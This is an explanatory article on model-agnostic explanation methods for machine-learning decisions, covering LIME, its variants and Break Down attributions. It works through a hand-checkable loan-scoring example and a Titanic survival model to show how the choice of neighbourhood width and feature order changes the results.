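# Model-agnostic explanations of AI decisions: how they work, how they divide a decision into stages, and where they fail

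## What a model-agnostic explanation is

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. It learns its rule for doing this from past examples, and the rule often contains so many numbers that nobody can tell by reading it why an applicant received a particular score. A model-agnostic explanation accounts for the score using only the model's inputs and outputs. To build one, an analyst sends the model altered copies of the application and records how the score changes. The same procedure works on any kind of model because it doesn't require looking inside the model.

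Researchers call a model that they treat in this way a black box. *Explainable AI Without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) defines it only as a mathematical transformation f that maps inputs x to outputs y, so that y = f(x). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds: functions too complicated for any human to understand, and functions that a company owns and keeps secret. In both cases, analysts can query the model, but they either don't know how it computes its answers or don't use that information. A one-line formula is also a black box if the analyst looks only at its inputs and outputs.

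### Why a prediction may need explaining

A person affected by a decision may want to contest it. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. According to a summary by the Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". This requirement is hard for a model-agnostic explanation to meet, because an analyst builds the explanation without looking inside the procedure it describes.

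A borrower might want such a right because credit agencies can score the same person very differently. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points among Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. It concludes that the three systems either have very different undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. It also describes a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. The application data did not mention ethnicity, but the program lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities based on surnames and places of birth.

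Developers also use explanations to find faults that testing misses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome to be predicted. A model trained on it scores well in testing, because the test data share the flaw, and then fails in a hospital. The problem would be hard to spot from the predictions alone, but a list of the features (pieces of the input) behind a single prediction would include the ID number. The paper's other example is a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can check that list against medical knowledge, which would be impossible if the software gave only the prediction.

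### A loan that can be checked by hand

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three yes/no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and a clean repayment record (R), each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

score = 0.1 + 0.2 I + 0.1 R + 0.5 I D

and the bank approves the loan at 0.5 or more. Among the applicants the three features are independent, and each is as likely to be yes as no, so the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common.

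| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Clean record (R) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0.2 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0.2 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 0.3 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 0.4 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

The average score is 0.375. The applicant with all three advantages scores 0.9, and an analyst who cannot see the formula wants to know why.

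The obvious experiment is to change one feature at a time. Each altered copy of the input is called a perturbation. Switching only the record to "no" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8. Switching only debt from low to high lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4, and the bank now refuses. Switching only income to low lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2. The three features therefore seem to contribute 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of 1.3. But an applicant with none of the advantages scores 0.1, only 0.8 below the applicant with all of them.

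The surplus of 0.5 comes from the last term of the formula, which requires both high income and low debt. Taking away either one removes the whole 0.5, so the experiment counts it twice. This is an interaction, meaning an effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects. Low debt adds 0.5 for an applicant with a high income and nothing for one without. Any method that assigns a single number to "low debt" needs a rule for how much of the shared 0.5 to credit to it, and the queries do not determine that rule.

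The clean record always adds 0.1 to the score but never changes a decision, so an explanation of the score and an explanation of the approval can correctly list different features. How much the clean record contributes also depends on the baseline, which is the input or population the applicant is compared with. It contributes 0.1 compared with an otherwise identical applicant with a bad record, but 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 compared with the whole population, half of whom have clean records. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) illustrates this with a student's weighted average grade. The number of credits determines how important a course is without any comparison, but whether the course pulled the student up or down depends on which other students they are compared with.

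An analyst can also summarise the queries with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box. The rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" is a surrogate for the bank's decisions. It happens to match all eight, but it doesn't reproduce the scores. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) distinguishes global surrogates, which cover the entire range of inputs, from local ones, which cover a single data point. More generally, a local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole.

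Eight queries cover every possible applicant in the loan example. Thirty yes/no features would allow more than a billion applicants, so in practice analysts query a sample. Some of the altered copies may also describe people who could not exist. If a form records marital status as separate yes/no boxes, random switching will produce people who are both single and married. Främling notes that random replacement can produce inputs that are impossible or far from anything in the training data, where the model's answers may mean little. The loan example avoids this problem because its features are independent, but real income and debt seldom are.

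### Readable models and methods that look inside

Model-agnostic explanations are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces them after the model is trained. One alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features, which people can read directly. Another is to examine a complex model's internals, such as a neural network's gradients, which measure how much its output changes with small changes in its input or internal values. These model-specific methods can work without sampling altered inputs, but they need access to the model's parameters, and each applies to only one family of models.

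Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. She calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains, because the team could find and correct errors in the data. For predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, a list of three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors.

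Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin make the opposing case in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), using tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short set of rules, and negation ("This is not bad.") makes the task harder. They also point out that an explanation made from outside the model can use words even if the model works on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words. A company can therefore replace one model with another, or compare two, and keep the explanations in the same format.

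The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues grant that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, and Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Credit scoring, the usual example in the explanation literature, mostly uses tabular data, where Rudin's argument is strongest. Model-agnostic methods often remain relevant there because lenders keep their models secret, and an outside auditor may be allowed to query a model but not to read it.

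A readable design also does not guarantee that people will interpret the model correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that assigns numerical weights to the parts of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

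### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome.

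Fidelity, a narrower term than faithfulness, is the measured agreement between a surrogate and the model on a stated set of inputs. It can be high when faithfulness is low. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both inputs in the data, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce most of the predictions. A defendant would then read "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", although the model never received that information. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that an explanation made without access to a model's internals reflects its decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass a strict test of faithfulness, since every explanation simplifies, and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of as a yes or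 no.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the analyst recomputes it, or slightly changes the input or the method's settings. Recomputing can change the explanation because the queries are usually a random sample, a weakness that *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) calls sampling variability. Stability is worth having, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that printed "income was high" for every applicant would be perfectly stable. Some changes are also correct. When an applicant's income goes from low to high, the explanation should change because debt now affects the decision.

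### Three things called stages

Writers on explanation speak of stages or steps in three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) found that the prominent model-agnostic explanation techniques all follow the four steps in the paper's title. In the loan example, the analyst selects the applicant who scored 0.9 (sampling), switches debt to high (intervention), gets 0.4 from the model (prediction) and subtracts to find a drop of 0.5 (aggregation). With more applicants, the analyst might average the results or fit a surrogate model in the last step. The bank carried out none of these steps when it approved the loan.

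The account that the reader receives also has steps. It could explain the approval as "income is high; given that, debt is low; so the bank approves", or it could put debt first. Both versions are correct, and the order is a choice of presentation, but a reader of the first could easily conclude that the bank looked at income before debt.

The system itself also passes through stages. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) describes a model as a chain of transformation steps, each causing the next. The model's design sets these steps, which are the layers in a neural network or the successive tests in a decision tree. In the bank's formula, they are a few multiplications, a sum and a comparison with 0.5. A real lender might run a fraud check before the scoring model and send borderline scores to a clerk afterwards.

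Queries alone can show what a system computes, but an analyst who wants to know the order of its steps needs the design documents, the code or a record of the intermediate results. Rizzo and colleagues consider a model that tells zebras from salmon. It might respond to the animals' anatomy (stripes or gills) or to their surroundings (savanna or river), and a picture of a zebra standing in a river could separate these possibilities. But suppose a second bank looks up the eight scores in a table, without multiplying or adding anything. It gives the same answer as the first bank to every possible query, so no model-agnostic method can tell the two apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If "reasoning" means the actual steps of computation, the two banks are a counterexample.

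### Where the approach came from

The complaint about black boxes is at least thirty years old. *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks* (Främling and Graillot, 1995) used the phrase "black box" for the lack of explanations that held back neural networks in areas such as choosing sites for projects with an environmental impact. Främling's method, Contextual Importance and Utility, varied one feature or a group of features while holding the rest at their values in the case at hand, much like the switching experiment on the loan, and measured importance by the spread of the outputs. It explained single outcomes and needed no surrogate. According to *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, no paper on the method appeared between 1996 and 2019.

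In the 1990s, most researchers wanted a readable copy of the whole model. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that built a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. Ordinary tree-building algorithms have fewer examples to work with further down the tree. TREPAN could make up for this by generating new cases for the network to label, and it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that the procedure did not depend on the model being a neural network.

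*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) returned attention to individual decisions. It explained a decision with a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small increase in each feature would change the probability of the predicted class. If a classifier gave only labels, the method fitted a smooth model to them and took the gradient of that model. One test used a classifier that separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The explanations attributed "not versicolor" to a smaller petal area for *Iris setosa* and a larger one for *Iris virginica*. A global summary that averaged the two would have shown petals to matter little, because the opposite effects cancel.

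In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues combined these ideas in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME perturbs a single input and fits a simple surrogate to the model's outputs near that input.

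## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. LIME relies on this by fitting a surrogate near that input. The surrogate is a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights are the explanation.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses features that a person can read, such as words or regions of an image. LIME records them as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a feature is present or unchanged and 0 means that it is missing or changed, so the original input is all ones. LIME then makes perturbed copies, usually several thousand, by switching random ones to zeros. It turns each row back into a real input, such as a sentence with some words missing, and runs the black box on it. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original and fits a linear model that predicts the black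 box's outputs from the ones and zeros. The reader receives a list of the largest coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and G is a family of readable models, from which the procedure picks the surrogate g. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted squared error:

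L = the sum, over all altered copies z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The model f receives the copy z, and the surrogate receives z′, the row of ones and zeros that represents z. If the model is a classifier, f(z) is the probability of the class in question. The copy's weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the copy. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

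In the 2016 experiments, Ω was zero for a surrogate with at most K features and infinite for one with more, which capped the number of features at K. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. It then refits the remaining coefficients.

The formula leaves the analyst to choose G, which could contain decision trees instead of linear models, as well as the readable features, the kind of perturbation, the distance, the width and the cap. Much of the later research on LIME concerns these choices.

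### Text, images and tables

For text, the readable features are the document's distinct words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes what the public software does by default. For each copy of a document with d distinct words, the software draws a number from 1 to d, all equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words wherever they occur. On average, a copy loses slightly more than half of its distinct words. Its weight depends only on the share deleted. At the default width, the weight is 0.98 for a copy that has lost a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

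Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this data set that would not be useful elsewhere.

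For images, the readable features are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour. LIME greys out some patches and runs the model again. In one test, Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32. The patches that counted most towards this label showed the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of patches can't show why, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

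Tables need more preparation because a number such as income has no obvious "absent" state. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. The software uses a data set to divide each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of people. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value within that bin. The readable feature is 1 if the copy landed in the same bin as the original and 0 if it did not. An explanation might therefore give a weight to "income between 30,000 and 45,000" instead of "income". Any two applicants who share all their bins receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. The software picks each feature's bin independently, even if the features are correlated in the data.

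Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME to give an impression of the whole model. It chooses a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the data. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

### The loan with a surrogate

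The bank's score was 0.1 + 0.2 I + 0.1 R + 0.5 I D, and the applicant with all three advantages scored 0.9. The analyst can query all eight possible applicants, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

If all eight count equally, the best-fitting linear surrogate is

−0.025 + 0.45 I + 0.25 D + 0.10 R

Low debt adds 0.5 only for the half of applicants who have a high income, so its coefficient is its average effect, 0.25. High income adds 0.2 by itself and another 0.5 for the half of applicants with low debt, so its coefficient is 0.45. The surrogate gives 0.775 for the applicant who scored 0.9.

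Now suppose that closeness matters, and each feature that differs from the applicant's multiplies the weight by 1/4. An applicant with one difference counts a quarter as much as the original, and one with three differences counts 1/64 as much. The surrogate becomes

−0.22 + 0.60 I + 0.40 D + 0.10 R

and gives 0.88 for the applicant. The calculation is the same as before, except that people with a high income now carry four fifths of the total weight instead of half, so low debt is worth 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.40. The surrogate has become better near the applicant and worse far away. For someone with none of the three advantages it predicts −0.22, whereas the bank's formula gives 0.1.

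### Why the width changes the answer

The clean record has a coefficient of 0.10 in both surrogates because its effect is the same for everyone. Income and debt interact, so their coefficients depend on which applicants are in the neighbourhood, and therefore on its width. The table shows the results for the loan as the neighbourhood goes from wide to very narrow.

| Each difference multiplies the weight by | High income | Low debt | Clean record | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
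|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all count equally) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.775 |
| 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| almost 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The last row gives the same numbers as switching one feature at a time, which counts the shared 0.5 twice. The first row compares people with and without each advantage across the whole population. Both rows correctly describe the bank's formula. A report that says "low debt: 0.25" is incomplete without the width, because the width determines which comparison the number describes.

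In the loan example the width changes only the size of the coefficients, but in other cases it can also change their sign. Suppose the bank also subtracted 0.3 for low debt, perhaps because people who borrow little are less profitable customers. The coefficient for low debt would then be −0.05 with equal weights and +0.10 with the factor of 1/4. The same applicant could be told that low debt hurt or helped their application, depending on the width. Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal in practice. In one document they examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one at widths above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar reversal in a model trained on wine data.

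The default width for tables grows with the square root of the number of features, d. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives ¾√d. Under either formula, each difference in the loan example would multiply the weight by between 0.74 and 0.80. The coefficients would be close to 0.48, 0.28 and 0.10, almost the same as with equal weights.

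With more features, the copies differ more from the original. If ten features have four bins each, only about one copy in a million matches the original in every bin, and a typical copy differs in seven or eight of the ten. At the default width, such a copy still carries roughly half the full weight or more, so a "local" explanation made this way mostly describes how the model treats people other than the applicant.

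Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default neighbourhood is not truly local, but Garreau and von Luxburg consider it satisfactory and recommend wide neighbourhoods because the coefficients behave erratically when the width is small. At very small widths, almost every copy has a weight near zero, so the software's small penalty on large coefficients, negligible at ordinary widths, pulls all the coefficients towards zero. The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know what would have changed their own score needs a narrow neighbourhood, which requires many more queries for a good estimate. A wide neighbourhood makes estimation easier, but the explanation then describes the model's behaviour across the population. KernelSHAP, a method based on game theory, avoids choosing a width by fitting the same kind of regression with a fixed set of weights.

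### Early tests and later proofs

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in 2016 on models whose important features they already knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into probabilities) to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They limited each model to using at most ten words from any one review. They then checked how many of the words a model used appeared in LIME's ten-word explanation of each prediction. LIME found more than 90% of them on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's answer unchanged.

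This was a reasonable first test but an easy one. LIME could list as many words as the models could use. The score counted only whether a word appeared in the list, so a word with the wrong sign or a badly wrong coefficient would still have counted as found. The models were also small enough to read directly, unlike those people usually need LIME for.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, began to work out what the coefficients converge to, starting with linear black boxes and a slightly simplified version of LIME. They proved that each coefficient is proportional to the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature, so LIME finds the right features, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that it ignores, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and zero for the rest. The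 two features matter equally to the model, but the first appears almost three times as important. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

Their second analysis covers the default software for tables, and some of its results are reassuring. A feature the model doesn't use receives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Adding two models adds their coefficients, so the explanation of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is the average of its trees' explanations. For a linear model, the width no longer matters, so no choice of width can make a feature disappear.

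The number of bins can still do so. If a linear model multiplies a feature by λ, LIME's coefficient for that feature is

λ × (average value in the input's own bin − average of the averages in the other bins)

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input has a value just above zero. With four bins, the average value in the input's bin is 2.5 and the averages in the other three are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, so the coefficient is about 3.3 λ. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, whose average is 0. The averages in the other four are −8, −4, 4 and 8, and their mean is also 0, so the coefficient is zero however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

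A coefficient of zero is defensible for an input in the exact middle, because the coefficient compares that input with all the others, and a middle value neither raises nor lowers the prediction. The four-bin answer is harder to defend, because it gives 3.3 λ to an input just above zero and −3.3 λ to one just below, although the model treats the two almost identically. In either case, a small coefficient does not mean that the model hardly uses the feature.

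The results for text and images are mostly favourable. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that when the black box is a linear model of text, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's weight for that word multiplied by the word's TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. For simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that the prediction depends on. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that when the model is smooth, the coefficient of an image patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method needs access to the model's internals to add up its gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, while LIME gets a similar result using only queries to the model.

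All these proofs describe the limit that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. For text, the number of copies needed for the guarantee grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²), where ν is the width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is more than 10⁶⁹, so the theorem establishes that a limit exists but doesn't help in choosing how many queries to make.

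### Curved surrogates and closer samples

No linear surrogate can reproduce the loan score at any width, because the formula contains a product of two features. Shrestha and colleagues address this with HF-LIME, a version of LIME whose surrogate is made of line segments joined at chosen points and can include products of features. HF-LIME also draws altered copies directly from the area around the input, by choosing a random direction and then a random distance that is usually small. Ordinary LIME scatters copies over the whole range of the data and gives the distant ones less weight.

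They compared the methods on five data sets, including wine, diabetes and credit data, with three kinds of black box and six widths. For each input they measured the typical difference between the surrogate and the model at 50,000 new points nearby. HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. The paper's headline figure of 32% is the reduction relative to LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so most of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME came from the closer sampling rather than the curves. The curves did not always help. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at the default width, the error was 0.228 with LEMON and 0.287 with HF-LIME.

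A more flexible surrogate can also make the explanation longer. A surrogate with a product term could reproduce the bank's formula exactly, showing that high income and low debt *together* add 0.5. This is easy to read with three features, but thirty features form 435 possible pairs, and an explanation that needs many of them is no longer simple.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, instead fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies and convert it into a small neural network that gives the same answers. They then replace the tree's yes/no tests with gradual ones and adjust the thresholds to match the black box more closely. The black box in each of their experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's answers that the surrogate reproduces. For comparison,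 the equal-weights surrogate for the loan has an R² of 0.81.

| Data set | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
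| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |

An ordinary tree already beat the linear surrogate on six of the eight data sets, and on California Housing it accounted for most of the improvement. The neural version added between 0.07 and 0.36 to the ordinary tree's score. But the linear surrogate was the best of the three on Ames Housing, so a more flexible surrogate isn't always more faithful. Even the best surrogate for the wine data missed almost half of the variation. The gains in fidelity also came with some loss of consistency, most clearly on the Digits data, where repeated runs agreed less than with a linear surrogate.

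Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the neural version remains readable because a person can still follow a path from the top of the tree to a leaf. But once the tests are gradual, every leaf contributes to the prediction, so a single path explains only part of it.

### Fluent rewrites instead of deleted words

Deleting random words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may give unpredictable outputs for such fragments, and the surrogate is then fitted to those outputs. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with other words, leaving the rest unchanged, so that every altered copy is a proper sentence. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's answer and half to change it, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great". Each explanation uses only 20 copies.

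Replacing a word measures something slightly different from deleting it. Deletion compares "bad" with no word at all, while replacement compares it with whatever the language model wrote in its place. The coefficient of "bad" will be large if the replacement is "great" and small if it is "poor", so when the aim is to change the answer, the instructions tell the language model not to replace important words with synonyms.

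Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 each from collections about sentiment, hate speech and grammatical errors. People had marked the words in each text that justified its label. They scored the method by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 | 34% |
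| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Grammatical errors | 0.255 | 0.598 | 135% |

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The test measures whether explanations agree with people, but the classifier may have relied on words that no person would mark. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The method is also designed to target words that the language model associates with the sentence's sentiment when creating the copies. That could bring the explanation closer to human judgement without making it a more accurate account of the classifier.

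LIME's own scores are also odd. Its ranking scores 0.255, far worse than a random one, and reversing it would score 0.745, which is higher than LIME-LLM's 0.598. The same is true for hate speech. LIME's coefficients evidently contained information about which words mattered, but in reverse order, possibly because deleting words from an ungrammatical sentence rarely makes it grammatical. Until someone explains the reversal, the 87% and 135% gains are hard to interpret. The 34% gain on sentiment, where LIME scored close to chance, is the most informative of the three.

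LLiMe, an earlier method, let a language model paraphrase the entire sentence and scored only 0.439 on sentiment. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the low score to free paraphrasing, which changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so a linear surrogate cannot separate their effects on the prediction.

### When the model returns only text

LIME's regression needs a number for every altered copy, and classifiers usually provide a probability. If a model returns only a label, LIME can use 1 for the label in question and 0 for any other, but this loses information. For example, a surrogate fitted to the bank's decisions instead of its scores, with all eight applicants weighted equally, has coefficients of 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for the clean record, so the clean record drops out of the explanation.

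This method is harder to apply to a language model that returns only text. Suppose a chatbot receives an applicant's details and replies with a paragraph that recommends refusing the loan. The analyst can remove a sentence from the prompt and ask again, but must turn each reply into a number before fitting a regression. One option is to record only whether the reply recommends refusal. Chatbots often answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single reply is a noisy measurement. Even the average of twenty replies has a standard error of up to 0.11, as large as the effect of the clean record on the bank's score. Another option is to measure how similar each new reply is to the original. The coefficients then depend on the measure of similarity, and a reply that rewords the refusal might count as a bigger change than one that replaces "refuse" with "approve".

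*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training a surrogate on a large collection of the model's prompts and replies. The surrogate is a neural network that gives any pair of prompt and reply a score, called an energy, which is low if the two belong together. The network learns to do this by comparing genuine pairs with false ones. Some false pairs contain replies written by people or by other language models, which teaches the network to recognise how this model writes. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a reply to a different prompt, so that the network learns which sentences go together.

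A second, smaller network then learns to produce the explanations. The user picks a sentence in the reply, such as "I would refuse this loan", and the network selects the prompt sentences that most influenced that sentence. During training, the network scores higher when the selected sentences fit the chosen sentence well, when the remaining ones fit it badly, and when the selection is short. The last condition serves the same purpose as the penalty Ω in LIME. After training, the network can explain a new reply without querying the language model again.

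The trained network needs fewer queries than LIME, but it doesn't test its explanation of a given prompt on the model. LIME changes parts of the input and checks how the model's answer changes, while the trained network relies on patterns it learned from other prompts. If a sentence about the applicant's job tends to accompany refusals, the network may select it even if removing it would have changed nothing. Rezaee and colleagues include an optional training step that sends shortened prompts to the language model, which brings back some of this testing, but they describe their method as observational and not causal. Someone still has to try a different prompt to find out whether it would have led to a different reply.

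## Splitting a prediction into contributions that add up

A LIME surrogate rarely reproduces the exact score it explains. With equal weights, it gave the bank's applicant 0.775 instead of 0.9, so its coefficients don't account for the whole score. Another group of methods requires the contributions to add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The applicant scored 0.9 and the average applicant scores 0.375, so the contributions of income, debt and repayment record must total 0.525.

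### Fixing one feature at a time

*Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) introduced a method called Break Down. The analyst starts with the average prediction over a data set, then changes everyone's income to the applicant's, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions again. The change in the average is income's contribution. The analyst keeps that income in place and does the same with debt, then with the record. By the end every row is a copy of the applicant, so the average equals the applicant's prediction, 0.9, and the contributions sum to 0.525, the difference between that prediction and the starting average.

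| Order | Average score after each step | Income | Debt | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, record | 0.375, 0.600, 0.850, 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Debt, income, record | 0.375, 0.500, 0.850, 0.900 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The record contributes 0.05 wherever it comes in the order. Income and debt each contribute more when they come after the other, because the bank's 0.5 bonus requires both, and fixing one gives the bonus to more people if the other is already fixed. Debt therefore looks more important than income in the first row and much less important in the second.

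Staniak and Biecek choose a single order with a greedy search. One version repeatedly fixes the feature that moves the average furthest from its starting point. The other starts from the applicant and repeatedly releases the feature that changes the prediction least. Both give the first row of the table. They argue that one well-chosen order is easier to read than an average over many orders. They may be right, but a reader who sees only the first row cannot tell that another order reverses the ranking.

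### The boy in second class

The order can even change the sign of a contribution. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the forest predicted a survival probability of 0.964, 0.556 above the average prediction. They ran Break Down in two orders.

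| Order | Sex | Second class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | +0.81 |
| Sex, age, class | −0.19 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

Second class lowers the boy's chances in the first order and raises them in the second. The online book chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* shows the same reversal in the passenger records. Of all males aboard, 20.5% survived. The figure was 13.5% for males in second class and 40.7% for boys aged 16 or under, but 11 of the 12 boys in second class (91.7%) survived. Taking class first therefore gives −7 percentage points for class and +78 for age. Taking age first gives +20 for age and +51 for class.

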